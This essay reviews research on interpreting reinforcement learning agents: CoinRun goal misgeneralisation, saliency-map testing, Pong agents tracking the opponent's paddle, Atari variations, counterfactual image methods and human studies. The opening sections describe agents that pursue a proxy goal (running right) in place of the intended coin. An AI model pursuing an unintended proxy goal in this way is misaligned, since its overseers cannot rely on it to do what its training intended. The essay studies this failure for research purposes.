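To say that the agents ignored the coin is slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that. The coin's presence, or something that goes with it, therefore had some effect on them. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it.

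The paper calls this failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps the abilities it learned but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Formally, the failure occurs when the reward is low and the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of simple rules that map observations to actions. The researchers applied this definition to paths they had constructed in a small grid world. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

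Instead of pursuing the coin, the CoinRun agents might have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level or to keep going right. Both goals produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But its value estimate peaked just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, the estimate was also much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

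So the policy and the value estimate depended on different things, and neither depended much on the coin. Hilton and colleagues found their features through contributions to the value estimate, which the policy doesn't use to choose an action. Even a perfect explanation of the value estimate could therefore be a wrong explanation of the agent's behaviour.

In two maze experiments, agents' behaviour in a changed environment depended on which features had appeared together in training. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Even if a decoder had reconstructed the yellow line perfectly, researchers could not have used it to determine beforehand whether the agent was pursuing the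 colour or the shape.

### The same tools with the coin elsewhere

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum report from June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco applied the 2020 tools to levels with randomly placed coins. They also ran the network that Hilton's group had published, and it ignored the moved coin just as their own agents did. The two groups are therefore unlikely to have disagreed about the coin merely because they had trained different agents.

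The tools gave three results:

- In ordinary levels the coin made a positive contribution to the value estimate. In levels with moved coins it generally no longer did.
- In ordinary levels one feature clearly detected coins. When the researchers recomputed the features from levels with moved coins, several of them responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings.
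- During one run, the value estimate may have risen slightly at the sight of the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall.

jbkjr and Langosco describe the second result as somewhat inconclusive, which seems right. Replying under the report, Hilton pointed out that their altered levels came from the later version of the game, without the speed display, so the levels were more unfamiliar to the 2020 network than they had realised. He also noted that they had recomputed the features on the altered levels. The original coin feature might still contribute to the value there, only too weakly for the method to pick it out. And if it did contribute less, either the feature responded less to a moved coin or the value estimate gave it less weight.

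The tools therefore don't show whether the network failed to detect a moved coin or detected it but didn't use it. The behaviour does show that "it runs right to get the coin" is a bad explanation. The original analysis didn't identify this problem, although there was a clue in Hilton and colleagues' remark that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value, but a reader of the contributions would draw different conclusions about the coin.

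### Testing claims from saliency maps

Researchers had already found the same problem with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

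Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in a form that an experiment can refute, stating which concept is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. The experimenter then changes the state of the game and checks whether the claim still holds. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce images that the game would never render. Changing the game state avoids this problem because the game renders the new image. The change also has to preserve the concept being tested, as when a gap in a wall is shifted sideways but remains a gap.

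They tried this on three claims, using versions of two Atari games that they could control completely.

In Breakout, players often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. A bright patch on the tunnel in a saliency map suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel by shifting the bricks, the patch became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. This dependence on position undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show whether the agent does, because the test measured saliency and not where the ball went.

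In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. Irregular changes made the agent do worse, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. As the maps suggested, the agent depended on the displayed score, which a human player could ignore, but the maps did not show which changes would harm its performance.

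The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it. An enemy's saliency was almost unrelated to its distance from the agent, both in ordinary play and when the researchers moved the enemies.

The same procedure would work for claims based on latents. For example, someone might claim that a Pong agent follows the ball because one of its latents encodes the ball's height. To test this, an experimenter could raise the ball while holding the left paddle still, and record both the latent and the agent's move. If the latent changes but the agent doesn't respond, the latent is readable but this agent doesn't use it in that situation. If the latent doesn't change, its label is wrong, or at least its accuracy depends on where the left paddle is. Measuring only the latent would have the same weakness as the Breakout test.

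### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found real examples of the hypothetical Pong agent that follows the left paddle. They were testing agents designed to be readable by people. Such an agent receives a list of objects with their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and uses a decision tree to choose its action from these. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

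The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and this paddle was 0.996. If the heights were normally distributed, the earlier formula for correlated latents implies that someone who thought an agent was following the ball, when it was actually following the opponent's paddle, would still predict about 97 per cent of its moves. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide for the agent.

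Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Ordinary deep agents, which learn from images, had averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong. With the opponent hidden, both they and the readable agents fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a competent player.

For the readable agent, the tree and the altered game are evidence for the same cause. The evidence about the deep agents is less direct, since removing the opponent's paddle also makes every frame unfamiliar, and that alone might make a network play worse. A second variation reduces this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, and the agents did worse there too. However, low scores don't show where the agent's paddle went. The researchers could have been more certain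 if they had put the opponent's paddle at various wrong heights and recorded whether the agent's paddle went to the same height.

The readable design let the researchers easily repair the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden, which shows that the hidden version isn't too hard. To make the same repair to a deep agent, an engineer would first have to find where in the network it encodes the opponent.

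### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures across Atari games. They altered the games' memory to produce more than 224 variations, most meant to be easier than the original. One variation of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars.

The study tested people and agents on one variation of each of 15 games. The human study had 128 or 134 participants (the paper gives both numbers). Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, and fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze. Agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the deep methods tested, lost more than half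 their performance in 10 of the 15 games. The other deep methods generally did worse.

The contrast between humans and agents is striking but somewhat inflated. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the variations. The human players also all played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. A wider comparison, with about 30 variations of 17 games, reduces the bias from selecting games this way. Every type of agent still did worse on the variations, though IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert humans. The performance of the readable agents with decision trees fell least, by about 20 per cent. They coped well with changes of colour, which their list of objects filters out, but had more trouble with changes to how the game works.

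The scores don't fully support Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The CoinRun agent kept running and jumping well, so researchers could work out what it was pursuing. An agent that does badly when Freeway's cars stop might have learned some rule about moving cars, or it might behave erratically in frames unlike any it has seen. Its score would be low either way. Researchers have identified a specific rule in Pong, but not yet in most of the other games.

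These experiments remain very useful for rejecting explanations. If an agent can't cross the road when the cars are removed from its game, then "it avoids the cars" leaves out something important about what it learned.

### From the scene back to a latent

Changing the environment shows what the agent's behaviour depends on, but not which latents are responsible. A change to the scene passes through the whole encoder and usually alters many latents at once. If someone raises the left paddle in Pong and the agent moves up, the cause could be a latent for that paddle, a latent that encodes both the paddle and the ball, or several latents that no one can interpret.

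The choice of latent matters when fixing an agent's failures. If a CoinRun agent's encoder doesn't represent a coin away from the wall, the encoder needs different training images. If the encoder represents the coin but the policy doesn't use that information, better images won't help, and the agent needs training with rewards that depend on the coin's position.

An experimenter can find which latent makes the agent respond to the left paddle's height by combining a change to the scene with the kind of internal edit that Bush and colleagues made in Sokoban. She records the agent's latents for two frames that are identical except that the left paddle is higher in the second, then copies one latent at a time from the second frame into the first. Suppose that raising the paddle in the game increases the probability of moving up from 0.05 to 0.90, and copying the fourth latent alone increases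 it to 0.80. That latent then accounts for 0.75 of the 0.85 change, or 88 per cent. If no single latent has much effect, she can copy groups of them, since the agent may store the paddle's height in more than one latent.

Neither CoinRun group reported such a test for the coin. It would have needed only pairs of levels with the coin in different places, and could have answered the question Hilton raised in a comment on the forum report.

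## Evidence from counterfactual images and tests with people

To make a counterfactual image, a researcher picks an action the agent did not choose, and a program looks for a small change to the scene that would make the agent take it. Unlike freezing a paddle or moving a coin, this doesn't require someone to guess beforehand which object matters. In one example, a Space Invaders agent is about to move left and shoot. The frame generated for moving right lacks one enemy, so a viewer will probably conclude that the enemy was the reason for the original move.

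The search for a counterfactual image uses the agent's policy, which is an advantage over an ordinary latent traversal. Several research groups have tested whether these images help people.

### From latents to a new action to an image

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed the first method of this kind for agents that learn from images. It is meant for people without training in machine learning who have to decide whether an agent is fit for use. The method starts from the 256 latents that feed the last layer of the agent's network.

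Olson and colleagues tried the obvious approach of training a decoder on the latents, shifting them in the direction that makes the new action more likely, and decoding the result. The decoder redrew ordinary frames accurately, but the counterfactual frames looked unrealistic because such a shift can end in one of the holes in the latent space.

They therefore added a second autoencoder, which compresses the latents rather than images. It turns the 256 latents into 128 numbers, and its training pulls these towards a fixed distribution to leave fewer holes. The agent scored as well on average with latents reconstructed from these numbers as with the originals, so the compression loses little that matters for play.

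The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent on a real frame and compress its latents into a code w₀ of 128 numbers.
2. Starting from w₀, search for a code w that minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | D(w))). Here a′ is the new action and D turns a code back into 256 latents.
3. Turn the new code back into latents, and let the agent's last layer compute new action probabilities from them.
4. Use a separate image encoder to compress the original frame into 16 numbers.
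5. Give these 16 numbers and the new action probabilities to a generator, which draws the counterfactual image.

In step 2, the first part of the formula keeps the code close to the original. The second part falls from −0.7 to −3.0 as the probability of the new action rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

Without a further constraint in training, the generator would ignore the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers are enough to redraw the frame. So another network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the image encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The generator then has to get information about anything in the scene that is related to the action from the action probabilities.

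The generator therefore receives the action probabilities computed from the changed latents, but not the latents themselves. In Space Invaders, these probabilities are six numbers. Two very different changes to the latents produce the same image if they lead to the same probabilities. Olson and colleagues also tried giving the generator the changed latents directly, found no difference in image quality, and kept the simpler design. The image therefore shows what a frame like the original usually looks like when the agent has those action probabilities, which isn't quite the same as showing what would change the agent's action.

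### Changes to things the policy ignores

The hypothetical Pong agent that follows the left paddle shows the difference. If the heights of the ball and the paddle again have a correlation of 0.9, the ball's height also predicts the action well, so the image encoder has to discard both heights. The generator then has to fill them in from the action.

If the encoder discards both heights, the generator's best estimate for "down" puts the paddle 0.80 standard deviations below the middle and the ball 0.72 below. The ball moves 90 per cent as far as the paddle, although the policy does not depend on the ball. Most viewers would conclude from this image that the agent follows the ball.

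The generator's errors also cause misleading changes. Olson and colleagues trained it to disregard very small errors, so that thousands of easy background pixels would not outweigh the few pixels of a bullet. Bullets still disappear from some Space Invaders images, and a viewer can't tell whether a missing bullet would have changed the agent's action or whether the generator failed to draw it. Other errors are easier to spot, such as the Seaquest image with two submarines, when the game only ever has one.

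An experimenter could check whether each visible change affected the agent's action by undoing it. In the Pong example, she would recreate the counterfactual scene in the game, return the ball to its original position, and run the policy. The agent would still move down. If she returned the left paddle instead, the agent would move up again, and she would know that the paddle's position mattered. None of the image-generating studies below reports this test.

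### Translating frames from one action to another

An image that doesn't change the agent's action can't be a counterfactual, so before asking which change matters, we should check whether the agent takes the new action when it receives the image. Olson and colleagues argue that the probability of the new action is a misleading measure of quality, because it can also be high for an image that no game would produce or for one with changes too small to see. That is a good reason not to rely on this probability alone.

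In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) measured how often the action changes as intended, and proposed a method that doesn't use the agent's latents. They record frames from play and sort them by the action the agent chose. A generator then learns to translate frames from one group to another, much as similar networks turn horses into zebras in photographs. A second network predicts whether the result is a real frame and which action it belongs to. The generator is also trained to recover the original frame when it translates the result back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

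The table shows how often the agent took the intended action when it received the generated image.

| Agent | Possible actions | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ordinary reward | 5 | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 5 | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 5 | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 6 | 17% | 53% |

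An agent choosing actions at random would match the intended action 20 per cent of the time with five actions and 17 per cent with six. Olson's method did no better than that for most of the agents. Huber and colleagues are proposing a rival method, but Olson co-wrote the paper, so a careless test of the older method seems unlikely. The test may still be too harsh on both methods, because the agents normally receive four successive frames and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of one image, so nothing moved.

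Translation does not prevent irrelevant changes either. The second network learned what frames look like when the agent takes a given action, and in Pong those frames would have a low ball as well as a low paddle. The generator also altered 55 per cent of the colour values in the images for the Pac-Man agent rewarded for surviving, though by very little on average. When the agent's action changes, the cause could be the missing ghost that a viewer notices or a change of shade too slight to see. This is less of a problem in the Space Invaders images, where only 3 or 4 per cent of the values were altered.

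### Latents trained on outcomes

In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) train a VAE's latents on the agent's behaviour as well as its observations. Using recorded play, the VAE learns to reconstruct the observations and to predict three outcomes from the same latents: the agent's value estimate; its confidence, based on how concentrated its action probabilities are; and riskiness, the gap between the best and worst outcomes the agent expects from its available actions.

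A user can then ask what change to the situation would raise the agent's value estimate. The program moves the latents in the direction that raises the predicted value, and after each step adjusts them to make the decoded scene more plausible. In a scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II, the program added another target for the agent to capture.

To test whether training the VAE jointly with the outcome predictors helped, Yeh and colleagues also trained a VAE on reconstruction alone and added the predictors afterwards. In StarCraft II, the program reached the requested outcome for 97 per cent of 600 queries with the jointly trained latents, compared with 81 per cent with the separately trained ones. The jointly trained latents also produced fewer anomalous scenes, such as those with half-drawn units (46 against 107). This is decent evidence that training on reconstruction alone leaves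 latents poorly arranged for answering questions about behaviour.

However, the agent never receives the generated scenes. The same predictor is used to guide the search and to judge whether it succeeded, so a change that exploits an error in the predictor counts as a success. The latents come from the VAE, not the agent. A higher value estimate also does not always lead to a different action, as was seen with the CoinRun agents. Yeh and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

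### Finding a flawed Space Invaders agent

Olson and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the first, 30 people who were not experts in machine learning rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual images 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the method, without the second autoencoder and the image encoder, 1.93. They report no statistically significant difference between real and counterfactual images, but the gap is almost a point, so this is little evidence that people can't tell them apart.

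In the second and more important study, researchers asked 60 non-experts which of two agents was faulty. The faulty agent had been trained without being able to see its own ship. It scored about as well as the normal agent, and people could not reliably identify it by watching. The researchers needed several attempts to find such a subtle fault. An agent that couldn't see the barriers learned where they were, and one that couldn't see half the screen stayed in the other half, which anyone would notice.

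Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and what it couldn't see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation consisted of the original frame, the changed frame and a picture highlighting the differences. For each explanation, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. At the end, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered both questions again.

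Half of the participants saw counterfactual images. The other half saw real frames chosen from a set of 25 million. Among the frames where the agent had acted differently, these were the closest to the original in the agent's latent space.

| | After the videos | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images: found the flawed agent | 57% | 90% |
| Counterfactual images: named the flaw | 0% | 60% |
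| Nearest real frames: found the flawed agent | 63% | 47% |
| Nearest real frames: named the flaw | 0% | 17% |

The first group improved a lot, and practice is unlikely to explain why. The second group went through the same steps, but its success at finding the flawed agent fell from 63 to 47 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The correct answer is also certain, because the researchers created the flaw themselves.

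But this method makes this particular flaw easy to spot. In the counterfactual images for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. Participants only had to notice that one object stayed in place while others changed, and the tally made this hard to miss. Huber and colleagues tested the same two agents and found that images from this method led to the intended action only 17 or 18 per cent of the time. So participants could succeed with images that were mostly wrong about what would change the agent's action. They correctly learned that the agent's choices don't depend on where its ship is, but they may have learned little about what those choices do depend on.

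The nearest real frames seem to have failed because the flawed agent's latents carry no direct information about the ship. Two frames can therefore have similar latents even when the ship is in different places, which is why the ship often moved in these explanations. Participants had learned to read any change as something the agent watches, so the images led them to the wrong answer.

### Better understanding, lower satisfaction

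Huber and colleagues gave people a harder task using the three Pac-Man agents from the table above. They recruited 90 people online and assigned 30 to each of three groups. One group saw five typical frames from each agent, with the action the agent chose in each frame. The other two groups saw the same frames with a slider that gradually turned each one into a counterfactual image, made by Olson's method for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other.

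For each agent, participants picked up to two objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought mattered most to its strategy. Out of a maximum score of 3, the group without counterfactual images averaged 0.80, the group with images from Olson's method 1.18, and the group with GANterfactual-RL images 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the other two. The researchers had expected Olson's images to mislead people, so their one-sided test could not confirm that Olson's images also helped.

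One reason to read this result cautiously is that the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactual images, a rule that couldn't remove anyone from a group that was shown none. After all exclusions, the groups had 30, 28 and 23 members, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have kept only its more diligent participants.

The other, more serious reason is that the answer key came from the rewards. A participant scored a point for naming power pills if the agent had earned its reward by eating power pills. The researchers did not change the game to test whether the agent relied on the pills. With this kind of answer key, a participant who noticed that the CoinRun agents generally ignored the coin would have lost the point.

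The improved understanding did not help participants choose which agent should play for them. The three groups did about equally well, whether the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive Pac-Man agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

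Satisfaction ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from understanding, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have been misleading. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average satisfaction rating was 3.77 in the group without counterfactual images and 3.20 in the group with images from Olson's method. The paper reports only that the GANterfactual-RL group was not more satisfied than the group without images, but the one-sided p-value of 0.996 implies that it was less satisfied. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images, which may have lowered their ratings.

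### The kitchen the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "reverse world model" to explain the behaviour of a version of DreamerV3. The user names the action that the agent should have taken, and the agent's ordinary world model predicts the state that would have followed. The reverse model, trained on the same experience in the opposite order, uses that predicted state and the action to generate the earlier state that would have led to the action.

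Singh and colleagues present the result as the state in which the policy would have picked the action. Whether it is depends on the training data. If all the experience came from one policy, the reverse model would learn

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) · P(s)

where s is the earlier state, a the action, s′ the state that followed, and P(s) how often the agent was in state s. The policy appears in the middle factor, so states in which the agent tends to choose the action get more weight. But the other two factors can outweigh it. A common state from which the action reliably leads to s′ may win even if the agent seldom takes the action there. The stored experience also includes play by earlier versions of the policy. Running the current policy on the generated state would settle the matter, but the paper reports no such check.

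The study with people used a grid world in which an agent makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers trained agents in an environment that never changed, then altered something in it so that the agents failed. Seventy people watched videos of four failures, each with four snapshots. For 37 participants, every snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent expected. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

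| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The group with generated images was also more satisfied, reported more trust and less mental effort, and took no longer. These are the best results of any study in this area, and this time both satisfaction and accuracy improved.

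These results have a simpler explanation than a better understanding of the policy. The agents were trained in only one kitchen, so the generated images presumably looked like that kitchen. Participants who saw them could compare the altered kitchen with the original and spot the difference, while the others had no picture of the original. An ordinary screenshot from training might have worked just as well, even though it would have contained nothing from the agent's latents. Testing a third group with such screenshots would have shown how much the reverse model adds.

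The question also asked what had changed in the kitchen, not what the agent relied on. Here the two are probably the same, because the change made the agent fail. The first row is the most interesting case, because an agent that fails when an irrelevant object disappears was relying on something a person wouldn't have thought of, perhaps as a landmark. Even with the images, almost three quarters of the participants missed it.

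### Time, goals and "even if"

All these images change only what is in the scene. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that defining counterfactuals this way, as work on classifiers does, is too narrow for agents. An agent's choice can also depend on its current goal, on how it weighs competing objectives, or on what it expects to happen. A passenger who wonders why a self-driving taxi took a detour may need to know which goal the taxi is pursuing, which an altered view of the road would not show. Gajcin and Dusparic also note that two states can look alike and still be many steps apart, so an image that differs from the original by a few pixels may show a situation that the agent could not have reached at that point.

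*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) presents a later method from the same group that takes time into account. It generates "even if" explanations, which show a different state in which the agent would still do the same thing. The method tries sequences of up to three actions in the simulator, starting from either the current state or a few steps earlier, and keeps the resulting states in which the policy chooses the same action. Because these states come from the simulator, not from a latent search or an image generator, the game can produce every one of them.

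"Even if" explanations could help show what an agent relies on. For example, "Even if the ball had been low, the agent would have moved up" would expose the Pong agent that follows the left paddle. But a search through ordinary play would rarely find this case.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the explanations on 90 people, with an agent that has to shoot a dragon in a small grid of trees and walls. Each participant studied nine explained examples and then predicted the agent's action in new states without an explanation. The group given forward-looking examples got 78 per cent right, the group given backward-looking examples got 75 per cent, and a third group, given "even if" examples from a method designed for classifiers, got 69 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in their scores or in how they rated the explanations.

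Asking people to predict an agent's actions is a good test, but few studies in this area use it. Olson and colleagues had decided against it because earlier research found that people sometimes did worse than chance at predicting what agents would do in complex games. This study had no group without explanations, so it is impossible to tell whether the examples helped.

### Whether people can use latents directly

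In all of these studies, a program chose the change and people only looked at the result. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead had people adjust a generative model's latents themselves until its output matched a target. This should be quick if each latent controls one recognisable feature, but harder if the latents are entangled, because every adjustment then disturbs other features.

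On artificial datasets, performance on this task separated disentangled from entangled models much more reliably than the alternatives the researchers tested. It also separated different kinds of model trained on real images. The task measures readability much better than asking people to name what changes in a row of pictures, because a wrong idea about a latent makes the target harder to reach. But the models had no policy, so the task can't show whether an agent relies on the latents that people learned to use.

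The task would be easy to extend to an agent. Participants would get a frame, controls for the agent's latents and a live display of its action probabilities, and try to make the agent move down while changing as little as possible. Someone who believed that the Pong agent follows the ball would move the ball latent, see no effect, and have to revise that belief.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people concepts found in AlphaZero's latents. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and chooses moves with a tree search. The researchers looked for directions in the latents that separate the lines of play it selects from those it rejects. They kept directions that another network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters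 then solved chess positions that illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and solved new ones. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set.

The concepts have two advantages over counterfactual images. They are contrastive, since they come from comparing a chosen line with a rejected one, and they include consequences several moves later. The concepts had no names, and the grandmasters learned them from positions and moves, so people can apparently learn something from an agent's latents that nobody has put into words.

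The study had four players and no group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. A grandmaster may also find AlphaZero's move for a reason of his own, which could help him play better without explaining why AlphaZero plays as it does.

### Doing better without knowing why

A larger study from outside reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt that people who do better with an explanation have understood the system. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model's prediction. One group received no explanation, and another received an importance score for each feature. A third received ordinary counterfactuals, which describe one altered house that would have led to a different prediction. The fourth received counterfactuals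 that give a range of values for each feature.

Only the group given ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. Single-point counterfactuals, the closest equivalent of one counterfactual image, gave a smaller improvement that could be chance (p = 0.079). The paper calls ranges superior, but the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant either.

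Participants then had to predict the AI's output for new houses, and no group did better than any other. The explanations had helped some people use a prediction they were shown, but had not taught them how the model would behave. Participants in the group with ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide for them, at least when they had all the information about the house. More trust without better prediction is not obviously an improvement. The same doubt applies to the coffee-making study, where trust rose although the agents failed in every scenario.

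The house-price model takes ten numbers as input and makes one prediction at a time, so the result may not carry over to images or agents. But people are unlikely to find an agent with thousands of pixels as input and delayed rewards easier to predict than this model.

A study could test whether people learn what an agent's actions actually depend on by using the Pong agents that turned out to rely on the opponent's paddle. One group would see no counterfactual images, a second would see images made for one of these agents, and a third would see images made for an agent that follows the ball. All three groups would then predict where the paddle-reliant agent moves when the opponent's paddle is in the wrong place. If the second group did no better than the third, people would have learned about Pong from the images rather than about that particular agent.
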